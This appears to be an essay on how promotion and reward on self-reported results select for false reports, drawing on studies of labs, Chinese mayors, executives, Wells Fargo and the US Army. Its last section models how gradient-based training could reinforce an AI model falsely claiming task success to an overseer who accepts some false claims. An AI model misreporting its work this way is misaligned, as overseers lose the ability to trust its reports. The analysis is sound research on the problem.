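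Giving grants to the most rigorous laboratories worked well, provided the grants were small enough that laboratories had to keep applying. Even a lottery that excluded only laboratories with false positive rates above 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60%, compared with an unrestricted lottery. But both policies assume that funders can see how rigorous a laboratory is, and hospital head offices and hiring committees find it difficult to judge rigor.

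In many of these runs, the published literature improved much more than the laboratories did, because reviewers filtered out errors while hiring still favoured whoever got the most papers through review. If review later weakened, the laboratories would still be using the bad methods.

*Randomly auditing research labs* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added auditors who could see a laboratory's true record. Only 0.2% of simulations avoided a collapse to the highest possible false positive rate without audits, compared with 95% when audits covered 1.94% of papers. Closing the worst laboratories contributed little, and the audits worked better when they closed none. The audits achieved almost nothing unless audited laboratories, and those that had trained them or learned from them, were assumed to respond by working more carefully. The audits also failed when laboratories started with an effort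 of 50 or less.

### Reports inside firms

McEntire's *Dysmemic Pressure* (2024) extends the idea from scientific methods to the reports that employees send up a hierarchy. He uses "dysmemic pressure" to mean selection for ideas and practices that help the individuals who carry them but make the organisation worse at adapting. He combines an explanation based on strategy with one based on selection, and the two need separating.

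The strategic part begins with cheap talk, a theory that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. As McEntire summarises it, an informed sender sends a costless message to a receiver who wants something different. The more their wishes differ, the vaguer the messages become, until they carry no information, which economists call babbling.

In the hospital example, suppose true waits are equally likely to be any length from 10 to 20 weeks, and each manager wants head office to believe a figure one week shorter than the truth. Head office can't rely on exact numbers, because every manager would understate them, but it can rely on a report of "under 17" or "over 17". It takes "under 17" to mean 13.5 weeks, the middle of that range, and "over 17" to mean 18.5. A manager with a wait of exactly 17 weeks wants head office to believe 16, which is halfway between those two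 figures, and every other manager does best by choosing the true report. If managers wanted head office to be wrong by 2.5 weeks or more, no such dividing line would work, and head office would do best to ignore their reports.

In cheap talk theory, head office knows what managers want and allows for that when reading their reports, so it isn't fooled. It is right on average, though it learns less than it would like. The theory can therefore explain why reports become useless, but not why anyone would believe them. This creates some tension in McEntire's account, since an organisation that promotes people on their reports is evidently not ignoring them.

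The other strategic ingredient is Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men". When a boss judges subordinates by personal impression, a subordinate whose findings contradict the boss's opinion risks looking incompetent, which creates an incentive to report what the boss already thinks. Unlike the hospital managers' bias, this incentive needn't produce flattering reports, since a pessimistic boss would get pessimistic ones.

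For the selection part, McEntire draws on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on how culture evolves. Simple and comforting messages are easier to pass on than complicated ones. People copy those with high status, as well as whatever most others are doing. Copying the successful provides the inheritance that the Price equation requires, even without formal training. McEntire adds that people who report accurately leave or go silent. Leaving is a selection effect, whereas going silent to avoid trouble is an incentive effect.

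He sums up the theory in a formula:

Dysmemic Pressure ∝ f(Incentive Divergence, Transmission Ease, Verification Cost)

McEntire says this is a heuristic that he did not derive. The heuristic is that pressure rises with the gap between what helps a career and what helps the organisation, with how easily a message spreads, and with how hard the message is to check. But he gives no units and doesn't specify the function f, so nobody could use the heuristic to calculate how fast bias will grow. Someone could calculate this with the Price equation after measuring who succeeds and what their successors learn.

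His case studies mostly support the strategic part. At Nokia, by his account, middle managers knew that the company's phone software was falling behind but sent up optimistic reports out of fear. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers warned about the cold and their managers overruled them. His third case, the sales scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, also involves people who knew what they were doing. Selection may have helped make such behaviour normal, but none of the three cases shows sincere people rising because of habits they never questioned.

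McEntire predicts that reports will become more accurate if the person receiving them no longer judges the sender. Both parts of his theory imply this, but deliberate shading could stop at once, while inherited habits would last until someone retrained or replaced the people with them. McEntire has not measured either, and he calls doing so the most pressing task for further research.

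## Do real organisations promote on reports that are false?

To answer this, researchers need to know what candidates reported, what really happened and whom the organisation promoted. Few cases provide all three, because an organisation that could easily find out what really happened wouldn't have to rely on reports. The best one comes from China, where Suárez Serrato and colleagues compared the birth figures mayors sent to their superiors between 1985 and 2000 with figures the researchers later worked out from censuses.

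### Mayors under the One Child Policy

China introduced the One Child Policy in 1979. It limited urban couples to one child and allowed some rural and minority families a second. Officials enforced it with fines, sterilisation and coerced abortions. Provincial governments decided which mayors to promote, and birth control was among their highest priorities, along with economic growth and social stability. To judge birth control, they looked at the rate of natural increase, which is births minus deaths per 1,000 people in a year. Five-year plans set each province a target for this rate, and a mayor did well by reporting a rate below it.

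Village workers and neighbourhood committees kept cards on women of childbearing age and recorded their births. The mayor's administration added up the results and sent the total to the province. The mayor's career depended on this total, but the local workers had no direct stake in it. Suárez Serrato and colleagues therefore think any manipulation most likely came from the mayor.

The central government knew the figures were unreliable. It didn't judge mayors on the share of births that had official permission, because local authorities routinely reported an unbelievable 98% or 99%. In 1992 a national survey found that officials had under-reported birth rates by 18%, and the leaders of Guangxi province had to write a self-criticism.

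The census was a better check, because a separate statistical office ran it and visited every household. Suárez Serrato and colleagues used the 1990 and 2000 censuses to estimate the actual number of births in each mayor's area in each earlier year. Provincial leaders didn't have these yearly figures when they chose whom to promote. For the 697 mayors in the main sample, the average reported rate was 7.7 per 1,000 and the average census rate was 8.3. About 80% of the mayors reported a rate below their target, but only 74% had a census rate below it.

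Among mayors who reported meeting the target, reporting a rate lower by 1 per 1,000 raised the chance of promotion in a given year by 1.7 percentage points. Since the average chance was about 13%, this is a relative increase of 13%, as much as a mayor would gain from 10% more GDP. (A 2017 draft by Suárez Serrato and colleagues put these figures at 10% and 7%.) The estimate is not very secure, because if reports made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this strong 5% to 10% of the time. Among mayors who missed the target, reports had no detectable effect.

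Mayors' performance, measured from the census, didn't predict promotion. Suárez Serrato and colleagues conclude that provincial leaders tried to promote able mayors but in effect chose mayors for promotion at random.

The published analysis doesn't quite establish this, because it includes the reported and census figures together. If provincial leaders saw only the reports, the truth couldn't affect their choice between two mayors with the same report. The census figures would then not help predict promotion once the reports were included, even if the mayors with better reports really were better, as the promoted managers were in the first hospital pool. The 2017 draft has a more useful test. It uses the census figures alone and still finds no significant link with promotion. Some doubt remains, because errors in the census estimates would make a real link harder to detect.

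The 1.7 points also come from comparing each mayor's better years with the same mayor's other years. This removes lasting differences between mayors, including any lasting reporting bias, which is what promotion selects for in the hospital example. Simply comparing different mayors gives 1.1 points for reported performance and zero for census performance. That comparison is closer to the hospital example, but other factors, such as political connections, could more easily explain its results.

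Connections do seem to matter in Chinese politics. In *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, Su and Tao found that for provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, economic performance didn't improve the chances of promotion, while having worked with central leaders did. Suárez Serrato and colleagues tried to rule out connections as the explanation by looking at changes in the targets. When a new plan tightened a province's target, its mayors looked worse for reasons unrelated to whom they knew. This method gave a larger effect of 2.8 points, though with more uncertainty.

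They also found that reports affected promotion most where steady birth rates and migration made a good figure more informative. In fairly steady provinces, reporting a figure 1 per 1,000 lower raised the chance of promotion by 23%, but in the most erratic provinces it had no effect. This pattern fits leaders who were trying to identify able mayors better than leaders who were rewarding their friends. Su and Tao studied higher-ranking officials and a different measure of performance, so both findings could be right.

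### What mayors did when an audit was coming

In the theoretical model that accompanies the study, mayors choose how much to exaggerate. An audit is certain to expose a large exaggeration but exposes a small one only with probability p, and a mayor whom it exposes loses their job. When every mayor exaggerates, the result is

expected ability of the promoted mayor = w × (expected ability if reports were verifiable) + (1 − w) × (average ability)

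Here w is a weight that falls as audits get weaker and reaches zero when they reveal nothing. Any mayor who misreports in this model does so knowingly, so the paper doesn't claim that the false reports were innocent.

The data give some support for this. Suárez Serrato and colleagues define an audit year as the year before a census or a national fertility survey. In those years, the gap between the census rate and the reported rate shrank by 0.33 per 1,000, roughly half its average size. The 2017 draft attributed about half of the change to mayors reporting higher rates. In the published version, reported rates rose by only 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, and actual births fell by 0.29. Mayors seem to have brought births down towards the figures they were already reporting. Given how officials enforced the policy, this may well have meant more coercion.

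Some mayors, or their staff, probably knew that their reported birth rates were too low. If they had raised their figures whenever an audit approached, that would have nearly proved it. Stricter enforcement is weaker evidence, because a mayor who sincerely believed the figures might also want fewer births in a year when inspectors were going to count them. But a mayor with a fixed habit of undercounting would also have reported the fall in births, so reported rates should have dropped by about 0.29. They didn't drop at all. The undercounting therefore shrank when someone was about to check, which is difficult to explain as a sincere habit.

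So the case supports the claim that governments promote on false reports, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody intended the falsehood.

Even the evidence of knowledge has a weakness. The audits happened nationwide at the same time, so the study can compare audit years only with other years, after allowing for a general trend. Local GDP was also about 19% above trend in audit years. Suárez Serrato and colleagues suggest that mayors who couldn't exaggerate their results on births worked harder on the economy or exaggerated GDP instead. But 19% seems a lot for either explanation, and the audit years may have been unusual in other ways.

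### An experiment that separates incentives from selection

We can't tell from the Chinese data how much of the mayors' dishonesty came from competition for promotion, and how much from dishonest people being more likely to seek the job. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) measured both effects in a laboratory.

The researchers gave 119 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Queensland, five minutes to work on a sheet of 20 number grids. Solving a grid meant finding two numbers in it that added up to exactly 10, and only ten of the grids had a solution. Participants then put the sheet in a box, which the organisers promised not to open until everyone had left, and wrote on a separate slip how many solved grids they wanted to report. Only the slip affected their pay. The researchers later used anonymous ID numbers to match the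 slips to the sheets.

Under the piece rate, participants earned one Australian dollar for each grid they reported. In the tournament, each participant had a randomly chosen opponent. Whoever reported more earned two dollars per grid, and the other earned nothing. Everyone worked under both schemes, and half started with each. The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because no one had yet experienced the other scheme:

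| First round | Piece rate | Tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grids solved, average | 4.24 | 2.73 |
| Grids reported, average | 5.66 | 8.10 |
| Participants who over-reported | 36% | 68% |

This is an incentive effect, since the participants didn't choose their scheme. An employer who saw only the slips would conclude that competition had raised output by 43%, when it had reduced output by 36%. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that once people have decided to lie, solving another grid is worth less to them, especially if they expect their opponent to lie too.

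In the third round, participants chose their own scheme. Of those who had over-reported in both earlier rounds, 40% chose the tournament, compared with 24% of those who had never over-reported. After the researchers allowed for gender, attitude to risk and other differences, dishonest participants were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose the tournament, depending on the definition of dishonesty.

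The evidence for this selection effect is weaker than the evidence for the incentive effect. Many participants had over-reported by a single grid, which could be an honest mistake. When the researchers excused such errors by people who were otherwise accurate, the effect remained at 9 to 10 points under two of their four definitions. Under the other two, it fell to about 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was also small in practice. People who had over-reported in both earlier rounds made up 36% of all participants and a little over 40% of those who chose the tournament. In this experiment, competition itself increased dishonesty far more than the selection of who competed did.

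But choosing to enter a contest is different from winning one. The summary statistics allow a rough estimate of what an employer would get by picking the people with the highest reports. In the first round, with both schemes taken together, the standard deviation was 2.26 for grids solved, 5.95 for the excess and 5.66 for grids reported. The covariance of solving and excess must then be

(5.66² − 2.26² − 5.95²) / 2 ≈ −4.2

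With these figures, the earlier formula for the case where quality and bias are related gives the share of a higher report that comes from excess as (35.4 − 4.2) / 32.0, or about 0.97. Each additional grid reported on a slip therefore came, on average, with only 0.03 more grids solved. An employer who promoted the top reporters would have selected almost entirely for dishonesty.

Few real organisations would do as badly as this. The participants could claim any number of grids up to 20 without risking punishment, and their honesty varied far more than their skill at the puzzle. In the first hospital pool, skill varied more than honesty.

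The order of the rounds also mattered. Participants who began with the piece rate over-reported by an average of 1.4 grids under it. Those who came to it after the tournament over-reported by 5.1. Competition seems to have started a habit that continued after the competition ended. This complicates the hospital example's test for telling the two effects apart, because managers who got used to flattering figures under an incentive may go on reporting them, as if they had always counted that way. (The piece rate still rewarded lying, though, so this doesn't show that the habit would survive without any incentive.)

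Other experiments have had different results. Faravelli and colleagues cite one by Schwieren and Weichselbaumer in which competition made no difference to the overall share of people who cheated, and another by Belot and Schröder in which it increased both cheating and productivity. Participants in the experiment by Faravelli and colleagues could check whether two numbers added up to 10, so nearly all of the larger overstatements must have been deliberate. Like the study of mayors, this experiment is mostly about people who knew that their reports were false.

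### When nobody falsifies the figures

Overconfident executives, like those in Goel and Thakor's model, are better candidates for sincere error. In *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (Journal of Banking and Finance, 2020), Banerjee, Dai and colleagues tested whether large American companies actually favour such executives for promotion.

Banerjee and colleagues measured confidence through stock options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Executives already depend on the company for their salary and reputation, so a cautious one would normally cash in a valuable option once free to use it and put the money elsewhere. An executive who keeps it seems to expect the share price to go on rising. The researchers divided the average value of an executive's unused options by the share price, and counted a higher score as more confident.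 For example, an executive whose options are worth $30 each when the shares cost $100 scores 0.3.

The sample covered 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011, and 8,016 executives who had been at their company for at least a year. When a company promoted someone from within, the researchers compared that person with the other executives there, so differences between companies couldn't explain the result. A typical company had about four plausible internal candidates, which gives each a 25% chance of promotion. Being one standard deviation more confident raised that chance to 30%.

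The study's measure is weak because an executive might keep options for other reasons, such as having good private information about the company or working for one that discourages executives from selling. Someone who expects to become chief executive may also have more reason to keep them, in which case the prospect of promotion would explain the high score rather than the other way round. The researchers also didn't observe what candidates told the board, so the study can't show that boards believed false reports.

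Boards may even want confident executives. In an earlier draft, *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), Banerjee and colleagues found that slow-growing, low-risk companies were more likely to promote them, perhaps because the board wanted a change of strategy. Large, low-risk companies became more valuable after appointing a confident executive, but across all companies these appointments made no significant difference to value.

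Confident candidates also did better where directors sat on many other boards or were hard to remove. Banerjee and colleagues think such boards may pay too little attention to tell luck from skill. We would expect this if weak checking helps people whose records look too good. But the draft found no significant loss of value after these appointments either, so it isn't clear that the boards were making a mistake.

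The economists Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied firms that had reliable records of what each sales worker sold. The firms tended to promote their best sellers, but among the people they promoted, those who had sold more tended to be worse managers. In the hospital model, b was zero, but q measured skill at selling when the new job needed skill at managing people. Better audits wouldn't have helped, because the sales figures were already accurate.

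Their result is a reason not to infer false reports from disappointing promotions. People may do badly after promotion because they exaggerated their record, had been lucky, or had been good at a job that needed different skills. Suárez Serrato and colleagues could identify false reports only because they also had census data.

Evaluators also don't always depend on reports. *Meritocracy in a bureaucracy* examines promotions in Pakistan's administrative service, where corruption is common and decisions are not transparent. Even so, senior officials with a good deal of discretion were more likely to promote able juniors, apparently because they knew privately who was able. A provincial leader in China who had little more than a mayor's birth figures would have found it much harder to judge ability.

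## Is it true that nobody intends to mislead?

The Chinese mayors, and most of the students who greatly overstated their puzzle scores, probably knew they were misreporting. But people can be more or less aware that a report is false, and a figure that starts as a lie in one office may reach another where everyone believes it.

### Four managers with the same false figure

Suppose four hospital managers each report a wait of 12 weeks when patients really wait 14. They might differ in what they know:

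| Position on the scale | How the manager arrives at 12 weeks | Private bet on the true figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere error | Learned a loose counting rule and has no reason to doubt it | 12 |
| Belief shaped by wishes | Remembers the good months better than the bad ones | 12 |
| Avoiding the question | Suspects that a recount would look worse, and never orders one | Probably more than 12 |
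| Knowing falsehood | Has seen the figure of 14 | 14 |

The last column imagines that someone offers each manager money, in confidence, for guessing the true wait. This separates managers who believe their figure from those who don't, but it can't tell an honest mistake from a wishful one. For that we need many managers. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while wishful ones should mostly flatter. (Even this test fails after a few rounds of promotion on reports, because head office will by then have kept the managers whose honest mistakes happened to flatter them.)

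Under the intent-based definition of deception, the manager who has seen the 14 deceives head office, and the two who would bet on 12 don't. The manager who avoids the question is hard to classify because they neither believe the figure nor know it is false. The corresponding question for a language model is whether it represents its own output as false.

### Shop managers who misremember their results

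For *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2023), Huffman, Raymond and Shvets ran something close to this private bet with 239 managers at a chain of food and drink shops. Every quarter the company ranks its managers on profit, sales growth, an undercover shopper's visit and a senior manager's review. Every manager receives the full ranking, and a typical bonus is about 22% of base salary.

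In late 2015 the researchers asked managers to recall their rank in a table they had seen about two months earlier. An answer within ten places of the truth earned $1.50, and the researchers guaranteed that the company would never see the answers. More than half (56%) recalled a rank more than ten places better than their true one, and 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. On average, managers placed themselves more than 30 ranks too high, in a chain of roughly 300 shops.

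Managers at the bottom of the table could only err upwards, but the errors still tended upwards when the researchers left out the bottom fifth. Bad memory in general doesn't explain the pattern either. Managers who had done well in that quarter remembered it more accurately, even after the researchers allowed for their results in other quarters. Memories were also most accurate for a part of the bonus that depended on a whole group of nearby shops, as we would expect if people were protecting their opinion of themselves.

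The managers then predicted which fifth of the ranking they would reach next, and a correct answer earned them about $22. Compared with a statistical prediction from their past results, 48% were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Long-serving managers were just as overconfident as newer ones, although they had received far more feedback. Those who remembered doing better than they had were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident, but this comparison covers only 75 managers and doesn't show that the memories caused the optimism.

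This is the best evidence I've found that people can sincerely hold flattering beliefs about their own work even when someone regularly tells them the truth.

It doesn't show that such beliefs win promotion. The company ranked its managers using its own data, so remembering their results as better than they were couldn't improve their rank, and the overconfident managers performed no better or worse than the others. Such memories could help managers whose employer relied on their own accounts of the previous year.

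In a 2017 blog post, the programmer Buck Shlegeris argued that companies exert a "selection pressure for delusional optimism" about their products. The founders he had met seemed more self-deluding than ruthless, and he thought the easiest way to say something very confidently is to believe it. He gave no data, but a made-up example shows how this could work. Twenty candidates exaggerate by the same amount, ten knowingly and ten sincerely. The interviewers never check the figures, but they are good at spotting nervous liars and reject five of the ten who are lying. Ten of the 15 exaggerators who remain are sincere. Interviewers who look for liars without checking facts will therefore tend to select people who have fooled themselves.

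### How an optimistic figure becomes a deliberate lie

Sincere optimism may not last beyond the next set of results. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) studied 49 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had accused of misstating their accounts. They read every enforcement release for these cases and sorted the cases by how strong the evidence of intent was.

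They counted a case as fraud if the regulator named personal gain, through insider trading or higher pay, as the main motive and made at least one executive hand back the gains. Thirteen cases qualified, including Enron and Tyco. The test follows American law, under which people who sue for securities fraud must establish a "strong inference" of intent to deceive, and evidence of personal gain helps them establish it. In the other 36 cases, the regulator mostly cited a wish to meet a budget or forecast, or to lift the share price before raising money.

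This doesn't mean that three quarters of the companies were innocent, because an executive who lies to meet a budget is still lying. Schrand and Zechman call the misstatements in the 36 cases "intentional acts, not errors", and in 14% of those cases at least one executive went to jail. Only the first misstatement may have been sincere, and even then the executive may have knowingly added a little to the profits, trusting that next year's profits would cover it.

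An honest mistake can lead to deliberate deception when accounting rules make a small error grow. Suppose a company really earns $100 million every year. In the first year its optimistic chief executive, perhaps in an honest mistake, counts another $10 million that customers have promised but will never pay, and reports $110 million. In the second year the company has to deduct the missing $10 million, so an honest report would show $90 million. To report $110 million again, the chief executive must knowingly invent $20 million, and the year after that $30 million.

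In the 36 cases, the median misstatement grew by 18% between the first and second years and by another 26% in the third, though few cases lasted that long. Schrand and Zechman also compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industries. True profits fell by a median of 38% in the first year at the companies that misreported and 31% at the others, a similar decline. The misreporting companies therefore seem to have expected more than the others did, rather than to have been unusually unlucky.

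Schrand and Zechman had some evidence that their executives really were optimists. The executives were still hiring staff as profits fell, and their pay depended less on performance than their peers' pay did, which gave them less reason to cheat. But they mostly did not differ from their peers on other signs of overconfidence, such as education and gender, and Schrand and Zechman call this part of their evidence mixed. Two larger samples gave clearer support. In one, companies whose executives looked overconfident, judged partly by how they handled their stock options, were more likely to face enforcement. Banerjee and colleagues used a similar sign of confidence and found that executives who showed it were more likely to become chief executive. Boards may therefore be promoting people who are more likely to start with an honest overestimate and end up defending it with lies.

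We can't estimate how common honest mistakes are from enforcement cases, because regulators pursue the serious ones. Schrand and Zechman cite an estimate by Hennes, Leone and Miller that 76% of the corrections companies made to their published accounts between 2002 and 2005 were due to error.

### Middle managers who knew from the start

*Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) describes a deception that does not seem to have started with an honest mistake. One of the researchers spent 15 months in a telephone sales unit at a large telecommunications company. He had come to study new software and discovered the deception by chance.

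The company set targets for sales, calls and written sales plans, and both staff and managers knew they couldn't meet them. According to Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling*, managers counted internal calls and emails as sales calls, and some people logged calls that never happened. Staff copied the same sales plan from one customer to the next because they knew hardly anyone would check. They also took credit for orders that customers would have placed anyway.

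The managers worked hard to hide all this. Carrier Management reported that they chose which employees could meet senior executives, and even urged staff at a company function to act drunk and wander off to avoid talking to the executives. This effort at concealment indicates that the deception was intentional.

Da Cunha nevertheless told Business Digest, in *When pressure on managers results in misleading data*, that "no single person or group wanted to do this". He may well be right about what they wanted, since staff complained about producing the figures and managers complained about the targets. But someone who reluctantly logs a false call is still deceiving under the intent-based definition, because they mean the reader to believe it and would presumably stop if their pay and job were safe whatever the log showed.

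Penn State's *Middle managers may turn to unethical behavior to face unrealistic expectations* reports that some of the managers had learned their tricks from other managers, which lets a practice spread. But the published accounts mainly describe the incentives of bonuses and fear of dismissal, and don't compare the careers of managers who cheated with those of managers who refused. The executives believed the figures. They cut the number of field sales staff, who cost $225 more per customer contact, and so weakened a part of the business that really was selling.

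### Officers who no longer see a lie

US Army officers are harder to place on the scale. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) start from a 2002 study at the US Army War College, where both of them work. It found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. Commanders could rarely admit to leaving any of it out, so some of their reports had to be false.

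Wong and Gerras talked to scores of officers about how they coped. One captain described squads that picked their cleverest soldier to take an online course nine times, once for each member. Another said his unit had covered its quarterly training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around the radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls." A third had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, though he expected them all to break down if anyone tried to move them.

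Officers tended to begin these conversations with denials. They usually took about 20 minutes to hint at anything else, and then they spoke of "checking the box" or giving headquarters what it wanted. Wong and Gerras explain this by ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer who signs for a meeting that never took place may feel uneasy the first time, but after many such signatures, signing becomes ordinary paperwork.

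If these officers had to bet privately on whether the training happened, they would win, because they know it didn't. But their sense that the report is a lie has faded. One captain insisted that he had never intentionally given a false report, and officers like him may be sincere. We should therefore be careful about accepting people's word that nobody meant to mislead.

The accounting cases began with reports that may have been sincere and ended in deliberate falsehood, whereas here deliberate falsehood becomes a habit. New officers can also learn the habit from people who already have it. One captain remembered walking into the office as a new platoon leader and finding his sergeant printing training certificates with other people's names on them.

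Many of the people who receive the reports aren't fooled. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew the data were wrong, and one said he used to submit such data himself. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception", though strictly nobody deceives a reader who doesn't believe the report. The practice is closer to what cheap talk theory calls babbling. But somebody further along may take the figures seriously, or officers may misjudge which reports matter. Some officers thought it acceptable not to report a gun that had gone off by accident, while others considered this a serious breach of discipline.

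Selection probably plays a part. An officer who truthfully reports 85% looks like a failure if every other commander reports 100%, and one officer said the superiors he had to please had made the same choice long ago. A War College study found that inaccurate reporting was already rampant in 1970. But Wong and Gerras don't count how many officers admitted to each kind of misreporting, or compare the promotions of honest and dishonest officers.

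### Who knew what at Wells Fargo

At the American bank Wells Fargo, branch employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank's independent directors had a law firm investigate, and the resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) reports that people at different levels of the bank knew very different amounts about what was happening.

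Employees who opened accounts without permission knew what they were doing. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules. Employees who misbehaved mostly blamed pressure to meet their sales goals rather than the appeal of bonuses. The bank also tied promotion prospects to those goals and held up its top sellers as models, so it was selecting employees on their sales figures as well as rewarding them for sales.

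The leaders of the retail division knew that their goals were too high for many branches. People in the bank called the goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her chief risk officer also kept the number of dismissals from the board. When a committee of directors asked for the total in May 2015, it was told of 230, although there had been 1,327 in 2014 alone. The directors thought that Tolstedt and her colleague probably wanted to deal with the problem in their own way, not to encourage misconduct. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. Even if the directors were right about the motive, the two knowingly left the board with a false picture.

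John Stumpf, the chief executive, seems to fall somewhere between wishful belief and avoiding the question. The directors described him as an optimist "who refused to believe that the sales model was seriously impaired". Whenever problems came up, he blamed a few bad employees, and he was slow to order an investigation. The personnel department had many of the relevant records but never put them together. Another warning sign was that the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

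The directors' claim that they didn't know deserves the most suspicion. They wrote that managers had misinformed them, and admitted only that they should have pushed harder. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017), Bloxham complained that the directors had largely ignored the board's central role in the scandal. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the investigation only nominally independent. A leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it.

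If the directors are roughly right, people higher up in Wells Fargo believed the false picture of its sales more sincerely. The clerk who opened an account knew that the customer hadn't asked for it, while the chief executive saw strong sales and believed in them. The question of whether the bank intended to mislead therefore has no single answer.

### Does the argument excuse people who knew?

A critic could fairly object that "nobody intended it" gives guilty managers an excuse. If selection produces false reports by itself, the manager who told staff to act drunk can blame the system. In most of these cases, the people closest to the false figures knew they were false.

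Selection can produce deception without intent, but some managers may still intend to mislead. In the one-round model, a manager with half a week of bias has the same chance of promotion whether the bias comes from lying or from a bad habit. To judge whether a particular manager intended to mislead, we need evidence such as what they had seen, whether they hid it, and whether their figures changed when someone was about to check.

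Cases full of deliberate lies can't show that selecting on reported results produces deception without intent. The shop managers were sincere, but their beliefs had no effect on their rank. None of these studies shows sincere people rising because their habits make their reported results look better.

Responsibility also extends to people who never saw a false figure. Den Nieuwenboer and colleagues include upper management in their explanation of the deceit, and den Nieuwenboer said that upper management creates the conditions that "motivate" and enable deception.

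A superior who rewards reports without checking them can be responsible for getting false ones, even without wanting them. How much blame the superior deserves seems to depend on what they could have foreseen, how easily they could have checked, and whether they gained from not knowing.

The Army's leaders could have foreseen the result by comparing 297 with 256. Wong and Gerras note that by passing every requirement down instead of choosing among them, senior leaders gain "plausible deniability" if something goes wrong. The retail bank's leaders could also expect half their regions to miss an honest target. Superiors may also have their own reasons not to check, since an audit would take away good news that they use themselves. Da Cunha (2013), in *A dramaturgical model of the production of performance data*, found that leaders used inflated figures from below to impress others.

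As with the private bet, we can ask whether head office would check the waiting times if a bad result could do it no harm. If it would, it is choosing not to know, and it shares the blame with any manager who lied. A head office that skips audits because they are expensive, and has seen no sign of trouble, has a better excuse. That excuse gets weaker once somebody raises a doubt. Wells Fargo's directors did at least ask how many people the bank had dismissed, but then waited a year for accurate annual figures.

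## Does gradient descent select behaviours the way promotion selects managers?

People usually know something about what gets them promoted, so in organisations it is hard to tell whether false reports come from selection or from deliberate lying. AI training is easier to analyse because we know the rule that changes a model after each reward. We can work out whether that rule would favour false reports even if the model had no information that it was being judged.

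### The replicator equation in a training run

Suppose a model attempts many tasks and reports on each one. With probability p, it claims success whatever happened. Otherwise it reports the truth. So after a failed task it claims success with probability p and admits failure with probability 1 − p. If the first way of reporting earns an average reward of C and the second earns A, the model's average reward is

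pC + (1 − p)A

Training doesn't change p directly. It changes the model's parameters, and p changes as a result. In the simplest case there is one parameter, θ, which is the log-odds of claiming success, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50% and about −2.9 when p is 5%. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and so raises the average reward by p(1 − p)(C − A) times as much. Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, moves θ at a rate equal to that slope. To get the rate at which p changes, we multiply by p(1 − p) again:

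dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(C − A)

This speed partly reflects our choice of θ as the parameter. A variant called the natural policy gradient removes that dependence. It divides the slope by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a change in the parameter affects the probabilities of the outputs. Here the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so one of the two factors cancels:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(C − A)

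This is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, for a population with two types. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes a strategy as spreading when it earns more than the population's average and declining when it earns less. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) derives the same term for a learner with two actions and compares it with an equation from population genetics. The probability of an action corresponds to the frequency of a genotype, and the average reward to the genotype's fitness. The same term is also the selection term in the Price equation, which is the covariance between a habit and its reward. For a yes-or-no habit, this covariance is the habit's variance, p(1 − p), multiplied by the reward difference.

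Suppose that half of the tasks fail. The overseer gives a reward of 1 for each claim of success it accepts and 0 otherwise. It accepts every true claim and 30% of false ones. A model that admits its failures gets an average reward of 0.50. A model that always claims success gets 0.65, with 0.50 from the tasks that worked and 0.15 from those that didn't. Under the replicator equation, this difference of 0.15 raises p from 5% to 95% in about 39 units of time, or about 3,900 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

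The calculation uses only p and the two average rewards, not what the model believes about the overseer. A model that understood the overseer's blind spots perfectly would follow the same curve as one that represented nothing beyond the task, provided both began at 5%. Even though the overseer catches 70% of false claims, lying still earns more on average than an honest admission, which earns nothing. If the overseer caught every false claim but did not penalise them, C would equal A and p would not change.

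Ordinary gradient ascent moves p in the same direction, but the starting point matters far more:

| Starting value of p | Time to reach 95%, replicator equation | Time to reach 95%, ordinary gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 39 | 331 |
| 1% | 50 | 887 |
| 0.1% | 66 | about 6,900 |

Developers can adjust the learning rate, so comparisons within each column are more useful than comparisons between the two. A false claim that the model makes once in a thousand failures might never take hold in a training run of ordinary length. The same property makes an established habit slow to reverse. Hennes and colleagues show this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, an ordinary gradient learner has almost stopped playing tails, so it adapts slowly. It does much worse if it also has a third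 option that always loses.

Developers of large models mostly use neither rule in its pure form. Adam, a popular training algorithm, rescales each parameter's step using the history of earlier gradients. The times in the table are therefore only illustrative, but I expect the direction to hold wherever updates follow the reward reasonably well.

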